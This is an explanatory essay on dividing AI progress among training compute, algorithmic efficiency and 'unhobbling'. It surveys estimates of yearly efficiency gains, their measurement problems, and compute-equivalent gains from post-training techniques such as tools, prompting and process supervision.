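# Separating unhobbling from algorithmic efficiency in accounts of AI progress

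## The three-way split of AI progress

AI models have improved quickly since about 2012, and researchers try to divide the improvement among its causes. A common division has three parts: more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means techniques that let a model use abilities it already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put forward the third term in a series of essays in June 2024. Most of the difficulties with this division arise because unhobbling has no unit of measurement, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency share one. These difficulties matter in practice because forecasters often project each part separately, so how they categorize a technique affects what they predict.

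### How developers build a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but by default it only continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer.

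Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. One widely used form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those that people dislike. Post-training has usually needed less computation than pre-training and more human labour.

Other techniques change how people run a trained model without changing the model itself. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Tools are outside programs, such as a web browser or a calculator, that the model can operate. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control flow. These techniques generally raise inference compute, the computation a finished model uses each time it runs.

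Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Because the figures are so large, researchers mostly compare ratios, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold change, so 100x is two OOMs and 3x is about half an OOM. When two factors multiply, their OOMs add.

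### Effective compute

A bigger computer and a better algorithm can both produce a better model. Effective compute puts the two on one scale:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A is relative to some older method, for which A equals 1. C can include or exclude post-training, but the choice has to be the same for both models in a comparison.

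Suppose a lab pre-trained last year's model with 10²⁴ FLOP. This year it uses ten times as much compute, and its new methods need only a third of the compute the old ones needed to reach the same result. Then C is 10²⁵ FLOP, A is 3, and effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 times last year's figure. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's methods and 30 times last year's compute. The total gain is about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 OOMs.

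*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, contains an early calculation of this kind. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in classifying images fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

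Hernandez and Brown explained effective compute as the size of the training run that would be needed to match the models of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. They called their estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. This caution was justified because the 25x figure came from a single image task, while the largest training runs of 2018 included systems that played games.

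Using one number for A is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, has effective compute as its central input. Its developers acknowledge that this concept reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses that an improvement can help more at one scale of training than at another.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

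In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) applied this arithmetic to the progress from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and asked what had produced the jump.

He used Epoch AI's compute estimates: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He rounded the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to 2 OOMs and the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to 1.5–2, for a total of 3.5–4 OOMs, or 3,000x to 10,000x. He treats this as growth in base models, so the total excludes post-training.

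Algorithmic efficiency was harder to estimate because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. Studies of image recognition and language modelling pointed to gains of about 0.5 OOM a year, or 2 OOMs over four years. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years of new methods separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. That gives a lower bound of 1 OOM, and Aschenbrenner settled on 1–2 OOMs.

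His second argument uses prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 did when it was released. Larger models normally cost more to run, so better algorithms must have offset the growth in size. From a standard rule for how model size should grow with compute, he inferred that roughly half of the increase in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from algorithms. He calls the calculation naive. It infers the cost of training a model from the cost of running one, and some savings affect only one of the two.

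| Component | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Yearly trend |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (base models) | 3.5–4 OOMs | about 0.5 OOM |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | about 0.5 OOM |
| Effective compute (base models) | 4.5–6 OOMs | about 1 OOM |
| Unhobbling | "major" gains, from base model to chatbot | no figure |

In ordinary numbers, effective compute grew between about 30,000-fold and a million-fold. Aschenbrenner gives a yearly rate for compute and another for efficiency. For unhobbling, in the last row, he gives no number to add, only the description "from chatbot to agent".

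### The line between efficiency and unhobbling

Aschenbrenner separates two kinds of algorithmic progress. "Within-paradigm" improvements produce better base models and act as straightforward multipliers on compute. Examples include a better recipe for dividing a training budget between model size and data, and a more efficient network design. "Paradigm-expanding" improvements, which he also calls application-expanding, unlock capabilities a base model already has. He includes RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting, tools, scaffolds, longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and other post-training advances in this category.

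The clearest case for such a line comes from results he cites from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave GPT-4 tasks that required it to act as an agent and carry out several steps on its own. The base model succeeded on 5% of them. The version OpenAI post-trained for release succeeded on 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%. The base model was the same throughout, so none of the gain can come from a larger or more efficient pre-training run. However, the last increase came from several changes together, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

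His other evidence for unhobbling comes in a mixture of units:

- **RLHF:** people rating answers liked a small model with RLHF as much as a model over 100 times larger without it.
- **Chain-of-thought prompting:** the gain was equivalent to more than 10x effective compute, on mathematics and reasoning problems.
- **Scaffolding:** GPT-4 solved about 2% of the real software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, and 14–23% with an agent scaffold.
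- **Later post-training:** GPT-4 went from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

He gives no separate figure for tools, but he cites an Epoch AI survey that found compute-equivalent gains of 5x to 30x on many benchmarks for several such techniques. A compute-equivalent gain is the increase in training compute that would have helped as much. The figures for different techniques can't simply be multiplied together. The 100x for RLHF is based on which answers people liked and the 10x for chain of thought on which problems a model got right, so together they don't show that a model with both techniques is worth 1,000 times its training compute.

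Early in the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner proposes to trace all three components in units of effective compute. But he calls unhobbling the hardest of them to quantify and concedes that its gains are "hard to put" on the same scale as the others. He concludes only that they are huge, and roughly similar in magnitude to the gains from compute and from efficiency.

Part of the difficulty comes from the definition of effective compute, which measures how far an older method would have to scale to match a newer one. Hernandez and Brown had already noticed that this measure is sometimes not useful. They wrote that scaling up an early game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and that some comparisons give "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning".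 Tools are an extreme case, because a model with a web browser can look up this morning's exchange rate, which no amount of earlier pre-training would have supplied.

Aschenbrenner also explicitly counts unhobbling as algorithmic progress. He describes the techniques as algorithmic improvements that go beyond training better base models, and he suggests that efficiency and unhobbling together may account for most of the recent gains. His three-way split therefore separates compute from algorithms, then divides algorithms into efficiency and unhobbling.

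### Overlap and leftovers

The line between algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling is not always clear. Aschenbrenner lists context length as an unhobbling, but he also writes that more context is "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", because a small model with plenty of relevant text in its context can outperform a much larger model with little. He supports this with a measure of how well models predict text, which is also the usual way to judge a base model. By his own account, then, longer context fits both categories.

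RLHF raises the same problem in a different way. Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires holding performance fixed, so the result depends on which kind of performance an analyst chooses. If performance means how highly people rate the answers, RLHF looks like an enormous gain in efficiency, because it let a small model match one more than 100 times its size. If it means predicting ordinary internet text, RLHF doesn't count as a gain, because it was never meant to help with that.

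Other accounts divide AI progress differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the inputs to progress into compute, algorithms and data, with no category for unhobbling. Its example of algorithmic efficiency is GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Because this example compares finished models, any benefit from post-training counts as efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" for the combined gains from better algorithms and better data, and includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Aschenbrenner had discussed that ability as a future unhobbling. Adding an allowance for unhobbling to a rate of software progress from Epoch AI may therefore count the same gain twice.

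Because unhobbling has no unit, it can also become a label for whatever the other categories fail to explain. Suppose tests suggest that a new model performs as if effective compute had grown 1,000-fold. Training compute grew 30x and the best estimate for efficiency is 10x, which together explain 300x and leave a factor of about 3.3. An analyst with no independent measure of unhobbling can attribute that residual to it, and the calculation offers no way to check. But if efficiency really grew 30x, the residual is only about 1.1x, and if it grew only 3x, the residual is about 11x. The supposed contribution of unhobbling would change by a factor of ten even though prompts, tools and post-training had improved the model by the same amount.

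Errors of that size are realistic. The Epoch AI newsletter post, which gives its author's views and not the organisation's, offers a best guess of around 10x a year for software progress, with an 80% interval from roughly 2x to 50x. This estimate counts all training compute, including post-training. Aschenbrenner listed particular unhobbling techniques and gave evidence for most of them, rather than calculating unhobbling as a residual. But his total for the category is a judgement of rough size, so later users of the split can choose whatever number makes their totals add up.

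## How algorithmic efficiency is measured

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by choosing a measure of performance, collecting models from different years, and working out how much less training compute the newer models needed to do equally well. Which improvements count therefore depends on the measure. A better network design improves scores both on a test of predicting ordinary text and on a mathematics exam, but chain-of-thought prompting improves only the exam scores. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year, partly because researchers measured different things.

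### Predicting ordinary text

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3x a year, and much of the later work starts from that estimate. The paper measures performance by loss, the quantity that pre-training reduces. At each step in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers often report loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

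The test passages come from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Researchers have used both for many years, so results exist for models from both 2012 and 2023.

The method builds on a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset, and a, b, α and β are constants. The equation has no term for better methods, so two models with the same N and D should have the same loss even if one dates from 2014 and the other from 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues therefore added time:

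L = L₀ + (a / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (b / D^β) × e^(−qt)

The new symbol t is the number of years since a starting date, and p and q are the rates at which each source of error shrinks while N and D stay the same. A positive q means that a later model performs as if it had more training data than it did. This "effective data" grows at a rate of q/β a year, and effective model size grows at p/α. Because pre-training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of these two rates.

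With the fitted constants p = 0.004 and α = 0.068, effective model size grows at about 0.06 a year. With q = 0.036 and β = 0.040, effective data grows at 0.9 a year. The sum is 0.96, and e^0.96 is about 2.6, so the compute a lab needs to reach the same loss falls by a factor of about 2.6 each year. The published estimate, a median over many repeated fits, is that required compute halves every 8.4 months. That is 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.4x to 1.8x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2–6x.

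The researchers gathered more than 400 models, of which 231 had all the necessary information, and kept at most three from any one paper for the main analysis. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the omitted model's loss. Their preferred version drops L₀, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

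The estimated rate for effective compute is more trustworthy than its division between parameters and data. Neither p nor q is statistically distinguishable from zero. In repeated fits, p tends to be low when q is high, so the overall rate stays fairly stable while the division varies. Projecting the rate over long periods is also problematic. It implies a total gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but the researchers acknowledge that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x.

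The study deliberately excluded "post-training enhancements", including chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and methods that search through possible answers, because it was about pre-training. These techniques improve what an already trained model can do on tasks such as programming. Loss would also be a poor way to measure them. A model predicting the next word of a fixed Wikipedia article has no chance to write out intermediate steps, and RLHF doesn't aim to improve text prediction. On this measure, most of what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling adds nothing to algorithmic efficiency.

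Longer context is an exception, because it also improves text prediction. In a rough calculation, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the yearly fall in loss from longer context could be 10–60% as large as the fall they attribute to algorithms. They did not control for context length, so the 3x figure may already include some of that benefit.

### Combining benchmarks

Benchmarks more directly test what most people want a model to do, such as answer questions or write code. They also measure the effects of post-training. But no single benchmark covers a long period, because early models score close to zero on a hard benchmark and the best models score close to 100% a year or two later.

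Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0% to 100% and s is a number that sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had taken several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could find the capabilities and difficulties that best matched all 1,324 scores. The original GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available models improved by about 0.55 a year.

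To get from capability to efficiency, they used a second equation:

capability = k × ln(C) + m

C is training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and m is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, m rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the estimated rate of progress is 6x a year.

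The estimated rate of progress is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gives k = 0.20 and progress of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and 20x. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1x to 50x. When the researchers instead estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, k rose to 0.22 and the rate fell to 2.7x. This is probably because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20x.

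*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a different measure of performance, METR's time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 3.3x a year.

The researchers estimated that, in the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba Qwen 2.5 model families, ten times more training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. At that rate, effective compute must grow about 14x a year for the horizon to grow 3.3x a year. Training compute grew roughly 4x a year, which leaves about 3.5x a year for algorithms.

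They point out that their figure, unlike the loss-based one, includes post-training. The two figures, 3.5x and 3x, are close, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that post-training adds little. The 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x, and the conversion between compute and time horizon is based on only two model families.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

A more direct method avoids most of these equations. An analyst picks a score, lists the models that reached it in order of release, and keeps each one that needed less training compute than every model before it. The analyst then plots the compute of those models, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line should slope downwards, and its slope gives the yearly rate of progress. If the least training compute used to reach the score was 10²⁵ FLOP one January and 10²⁴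 FLOP the next, the line falls by 1 OOM a year, which is progress of 10x.

This works with loss as well as benchmarks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried it as a check on their main result and found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another early model.

The highest recent estimate also comes from this method. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen score levels, he fitted a line to the compute needed to reach it over time. The median line fell by a factor of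 16 a year. An average weighted towards the lines he trusted more fell by 1.76 OOMs a year, or close to 60x. After considering other studies, he gave an overall estimate of 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Each line rests on a handful of models, so one model that used unusually much or little compute can change its slope sharply. At an index score of 45, the first model on Scher's line was xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, and the fitted rate for that score is about 30,000x a year. At a score of 50, the rate is 2x. Ho, Denain and colleagues also got widely varying rates with this method, from 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x. They note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. That gap mostly reflects a difference between the two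 companies, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate it to 5¹²x a year, or more than 200 million.

A commenter on Scher's post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which have a reputation for using compute inefficiently, were responsible for the high result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter accepted that these models weren't the main cause.

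Scher's title refers to "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability level with less compute. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that a result is possible and can learn from the leader, sometimes by training on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). Fast catch-up progress is therefore not enough to establish how quickly effective compute is growing at the frontier.

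### Is reasoning training a bias or progress?

The same critic also thought the estimate was too high because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher asked why that should count as an error, since later models in an older dataset would be more likely to use the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and everyone calls that algorithmic progress. One possible difference, Scher said, is that reasoning models use more inference compute, so they may be replacing one kind of computation with another.

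The critic's whole objection was that Scher's analysis takes each model's score at its highest reasoning effort and ignores the inference compute used to get that score. Measuring catch-up progress is meant to show how much it costs to get a given result. Training compute used to be a good guide to this cost, but with reasoning models, a larger share of the cost comes from each use.

Scher replied that this matters little for catastrophic risks, because using a model is cheap compared with the budgets of many malicious groups. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic answered that the cost of running a model does matter for the hardest tasks that people currently pay to use AI for.

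The disagreement is mostly about what the estimate is meant to measure. Reasoning training reduces the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, so it belongs in an estimate of training compute. An estimate of the total compute needed for an answer must also include the extra inference, and reasoning training doesn't reduce that total by the same factor. Scher and the critic were closer in their forecasts. Each predicted how much less compute it would take, one year on, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open Chinese model from September 2025. Scher predicted about 20x less and the critic about 13x less, although the critic expected this measure to overstate real progress.

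### Differences between labs

The time-dependent scaling law makes the questionable assumption that all labs have equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly distort the result, because labs choose how much compute or data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

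For example, suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a test score, so that doubling efficiency adds 3. Lab A uses ten times as much compute as lab B, but B's methods are twice as efficient. A scores 50 and B scores 43. An analyst who assumes that the two labs have equally good methods attributes the whole gap to compute and concludes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points.

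A year later, both labs use ten times more compute and have doubled their efficiency. Their scores rise by 13 points. The analyst attributes 7 points to compute and the other 6 to better algorithms. At 7 points for every tenfold increase in compute, those 6 points are equivalent to about 7x compute, although the true improvement in algorithms was 2x.

The analyst can also underestimate algorithmic progress. If the lab with ten times more compute also has the better methods, the gap between the labs is 13 points. The analyst then thinks a tenfold increase in compute is worth 13 points, attributes all of the next year's rise to compute, and finds no algorithmic progress.

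Whitfill gives reasons to expect either pattern. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with superior algorithms can win with less data and may see no need for more. To gauge the effect, Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a moderate positive correlation between data and quality, and 93% with an equally strong negative one. The exact numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed labs differ.

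There is good evidence that developers differ a lot in algorithmic efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that techniques specific to one developer change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61x, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry came to only 7.5x over the whole study period.

Whitfill also gives rough evidence that the bias makes the estimated rate of progress too high. In experiments that hold the training method fixed, β, the constant for how quickly loss falls as data grows, is about 0.37. The 2024 study found 0.04. Since the growth rate of effective data is q/β, a value of β nine times too small would make that rate nine times too high. Applying this correction to the overall figure would reduce it from 2.7x a year to about 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. The 2024 team had attributed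 the discrepancy in β to the range of model sizes in their data. Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, later called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

Both 2025 benchmark studies largely avoid this bias by estimating the value of compute within individual model families, since the same lab trains every model in a family with the same recipe. But very few suitable families exist, which is why the studies' estimates have such wide ranges.

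### Better algorithms or better data

If software progress runs at 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet Ho points out that the two models have fairly similar designs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in experiments that some innovations save more compute at larger scales, which may partly explain how such similar designs could differ so much in efficiency. Much of the gain may also come from data.

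Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He thinks few real algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive effect. Forecasters often count data improvements as algorithmic progress because they subtract compute's contribution from total progress and attribute the rest to algorithms. Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test.

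He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, he believes, from large AI labs. Experts with doctorates and medical degrees write questions and worked answers for these companies, and labs also pay for copies of websites and software in which models can practise. A calculation based only on compute would count the benefit of this work as better algorithms.

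Millidge admits he is arguing from experience, not detailed evidence. The comparison between Llama 2 and Qwen3 also mixes several changes, because Qwen3 had more data as well as better data. But his argument shows how much measured efficiency depends on the test. He expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that knowledge, so losing it doesn't lower measured efficiency.

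None of the estimates above can separate the two causes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say their method can't tell whether models needed less data because the data improved or because algorithms made better use of it. In their fitted equation, nearly all of the gain appears in the data term. This seems to support Millidge, but Ho calls the evidence weak because small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain to the parameter term.

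Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2's recipe and a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. They couldn't compare losses fairly across datasets, so they compared the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

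At 10¹⁹ FLOP of pre-training compute, six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Changing both together was equivalent to about 15x compute in total, or 1.57x a year, which is much less than the 44x obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view so far, but it covers only small models and public data. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from nearly everything. They also stress that many improvements to model design made large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They cite these limits and their choice of benchmarks as reasons why their rate is well below 3x. The Pile, a dataset rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and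 computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-linked pages, probably because such material was relevant to few of the benchmark questions.

### The missing figures for post-training

The most useful current figure for a rate that includes everything is still Ho's February 2026 best guess of about 10x a year. It draws on the studies above and a few individual comparisons. In one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with about the same training compute, which suggests progress of 2–5x a year. Ho also allows for developers tuning models to benchmarks, but thinks this lowers the true rate only a little. Ho, Denain and colleagues had looked for such tuning by comparing benchmarks that labs advertise with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

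A better figure would require each model's capability, release date and total training compute. Developers publish very little about post-training compute, and for many leading models they publish no compute figures. Most databases therefore record only pre-training compute, even when post-training has raised the model's benchmark score.

Leaving out post-training compute didn't matter much while post-training was small. Scher thought it was below 10% of pre-training compute for most of the models in his data. But suppose an old model used 10 units of compute, nearly all for pre-training, and a new one reaches the same score with 2 units of pre-training and 2 of post-training. Counting only pre-training, efficiency improved by 5x, but the real improvement was 2.5x. Such errors grow as labs spend more on reasoning training, and outsiders can't correct them without knowing how much compute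 went to post-training. The main published rate of improvement for post-training that Ho knows of is 3x a year. It comes from a safety policy in which Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Includes benefits of post-training? | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | No | 2.7x, usually rounded to 3x | 1.8x–6.4x |
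| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | No | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of software tasks | Yes | 3.5x | 2x–37x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 combined benchmarks | Yes | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Scher (MIRI) | Least compute for a fixed benchmark score | Yes | 16x (median) or about 60x (weighted) | 2x–30,000x between score levels |
| Ho's best guess | Judgement across studies | Yes, and counts its compute | 10x | 2x–50x |

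The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others are the spread between different versions of a calculation. The narrow range for Patel and Han covers random variation within one experiment and leaves out their uncertainty about larger models.

Later work in 2026 has mostly reused these figures. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject through September, contains no newer yearly estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) combines the loss-based rate with a similar rate of about 3x, derived from falling prices for using models, and treats their agreement as support for a common baseline. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a policy paper, gives a single range of 3x to 60x for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capabilities.

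The low end of that range, 3x, measures improvement in pre-training by loss, while the high end, 60x, measures how fast developers catch up with an existing benchmark score, with post-training included. *The Closing Window* is about how soon someone could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster, so a catch-up rate is the relevant kind. The choice matters because over three years, 3x a year cuts the compute required by a factor of 27, while 60x a year cuts it by a factor of 216,000.

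## Expressing unhobbling as extra training compute

The main attempt to give unhobbling a unit is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* in December 2023, six months before Aschenbrenner's essays. The range of 5x to 30x that Aschenbrenner cited uses this measure. If a new prompt helps as much as training with five times as much compute, its CEG is 5, or about 0.7 OOM. In principle, an analyst can add that 0.7 OOM to the OOMs from training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

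The researchers applied the measure to "post-training enhancements", their term for any technique that developers or users apply after initial training, including fine-tuning, prompts, tools and scaffolds. This covers nearly everything Aschenbrenner later called unhobbling, but a technique counts as unhobbling only if the base model already had the ability it brings out. Fine-tuning a model on a large collection of scientific papers is a post-training enhancement even if the model learns mathematics it didn't know before.

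### The calculation

A CEG takes four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Training compute here means pre-training compute only, and Davidson and colleagues separately list the compute that the technique uses. They also specify compute-optimal training, which balances model size and data to get the best result for the compute.

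Step 3 is the difficult one, because usually nobody has trained a model with exactly C′. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had to estimate C′ from published results.

Their simplest method was to find a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Matching Toolformer without tools would therefore take more compute than GPT-3 used, so the CEG is more than 20, though nobody knows by how much.

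Where no such pair existed, they sometimes fitted a line instead. Suppose a score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A technique that adds Δ points then has

CEG = 10^(Δ/s)

They applied this assumption to a result from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues. The study was about verifiers, models that rate candidate solutions to a problem so that the best can be submitted. A developer can train a verifier by outcome supervision, which checks only whether each final answer is right. This rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Process supervision avoids this problem by having people check every step.

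With outcome supervision, a small model solved 52% of the mathematics problems, and a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute solved 72%. That is a gain of 20 percentage points over 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, so s is about 8.7 points per OOM. Process supervision added about 8 points, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10^(8/8.7), or about 8x.

A straight line fits any two points, so results from two models can't show whether a straight line is the right fit. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Lightman and colleagues tested two forms of outcome supervision, found that process supervision beat both, and said it was unclear which was the more appropriate baseline. Davidson and colleagues chose the stronger one, which gives a lower CEG. If a weaker baseline had made the gap 12 points, the same formula would have given a CEG of 24x.

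### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five overlapping types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Solution-choice enhancements generate several candidate answers and select one, and data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

| Technique | Type | CEG | One-off cost, as a share of pre-training compute | Inference compute |
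|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tool | over 20x on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT, trained to use a web browser | Tool | over 13x on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Memory retrieval, which looks up similar text | Tool | over 43x on one text-prediction dataset, less on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1x |
| Few-shot prompting, with solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | over 26x on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5x–50x |
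| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | over 10x on programming | none | about 80x |
| Verification of 100 candidate answers | Solution choice | over 26x on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| Process supervision of a verifier | Solution choice | about 8x on maths | 0.001% | unchanged from an ordinary verifier |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | about 5x on science, over 67x on maths | 10% | unchanged |
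| Learning from a larger model's explanations | Data | about 10x on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |

The survey also estimated that chain-of-thought prompting improved performance on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute by over 9x, and that InstructGPT's combination of instruction tuning and RLHF improved instruction following as much as an increase of over 3,900x.

The one-off computation required was small, but this measure leaves out human labour. Process supervision used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

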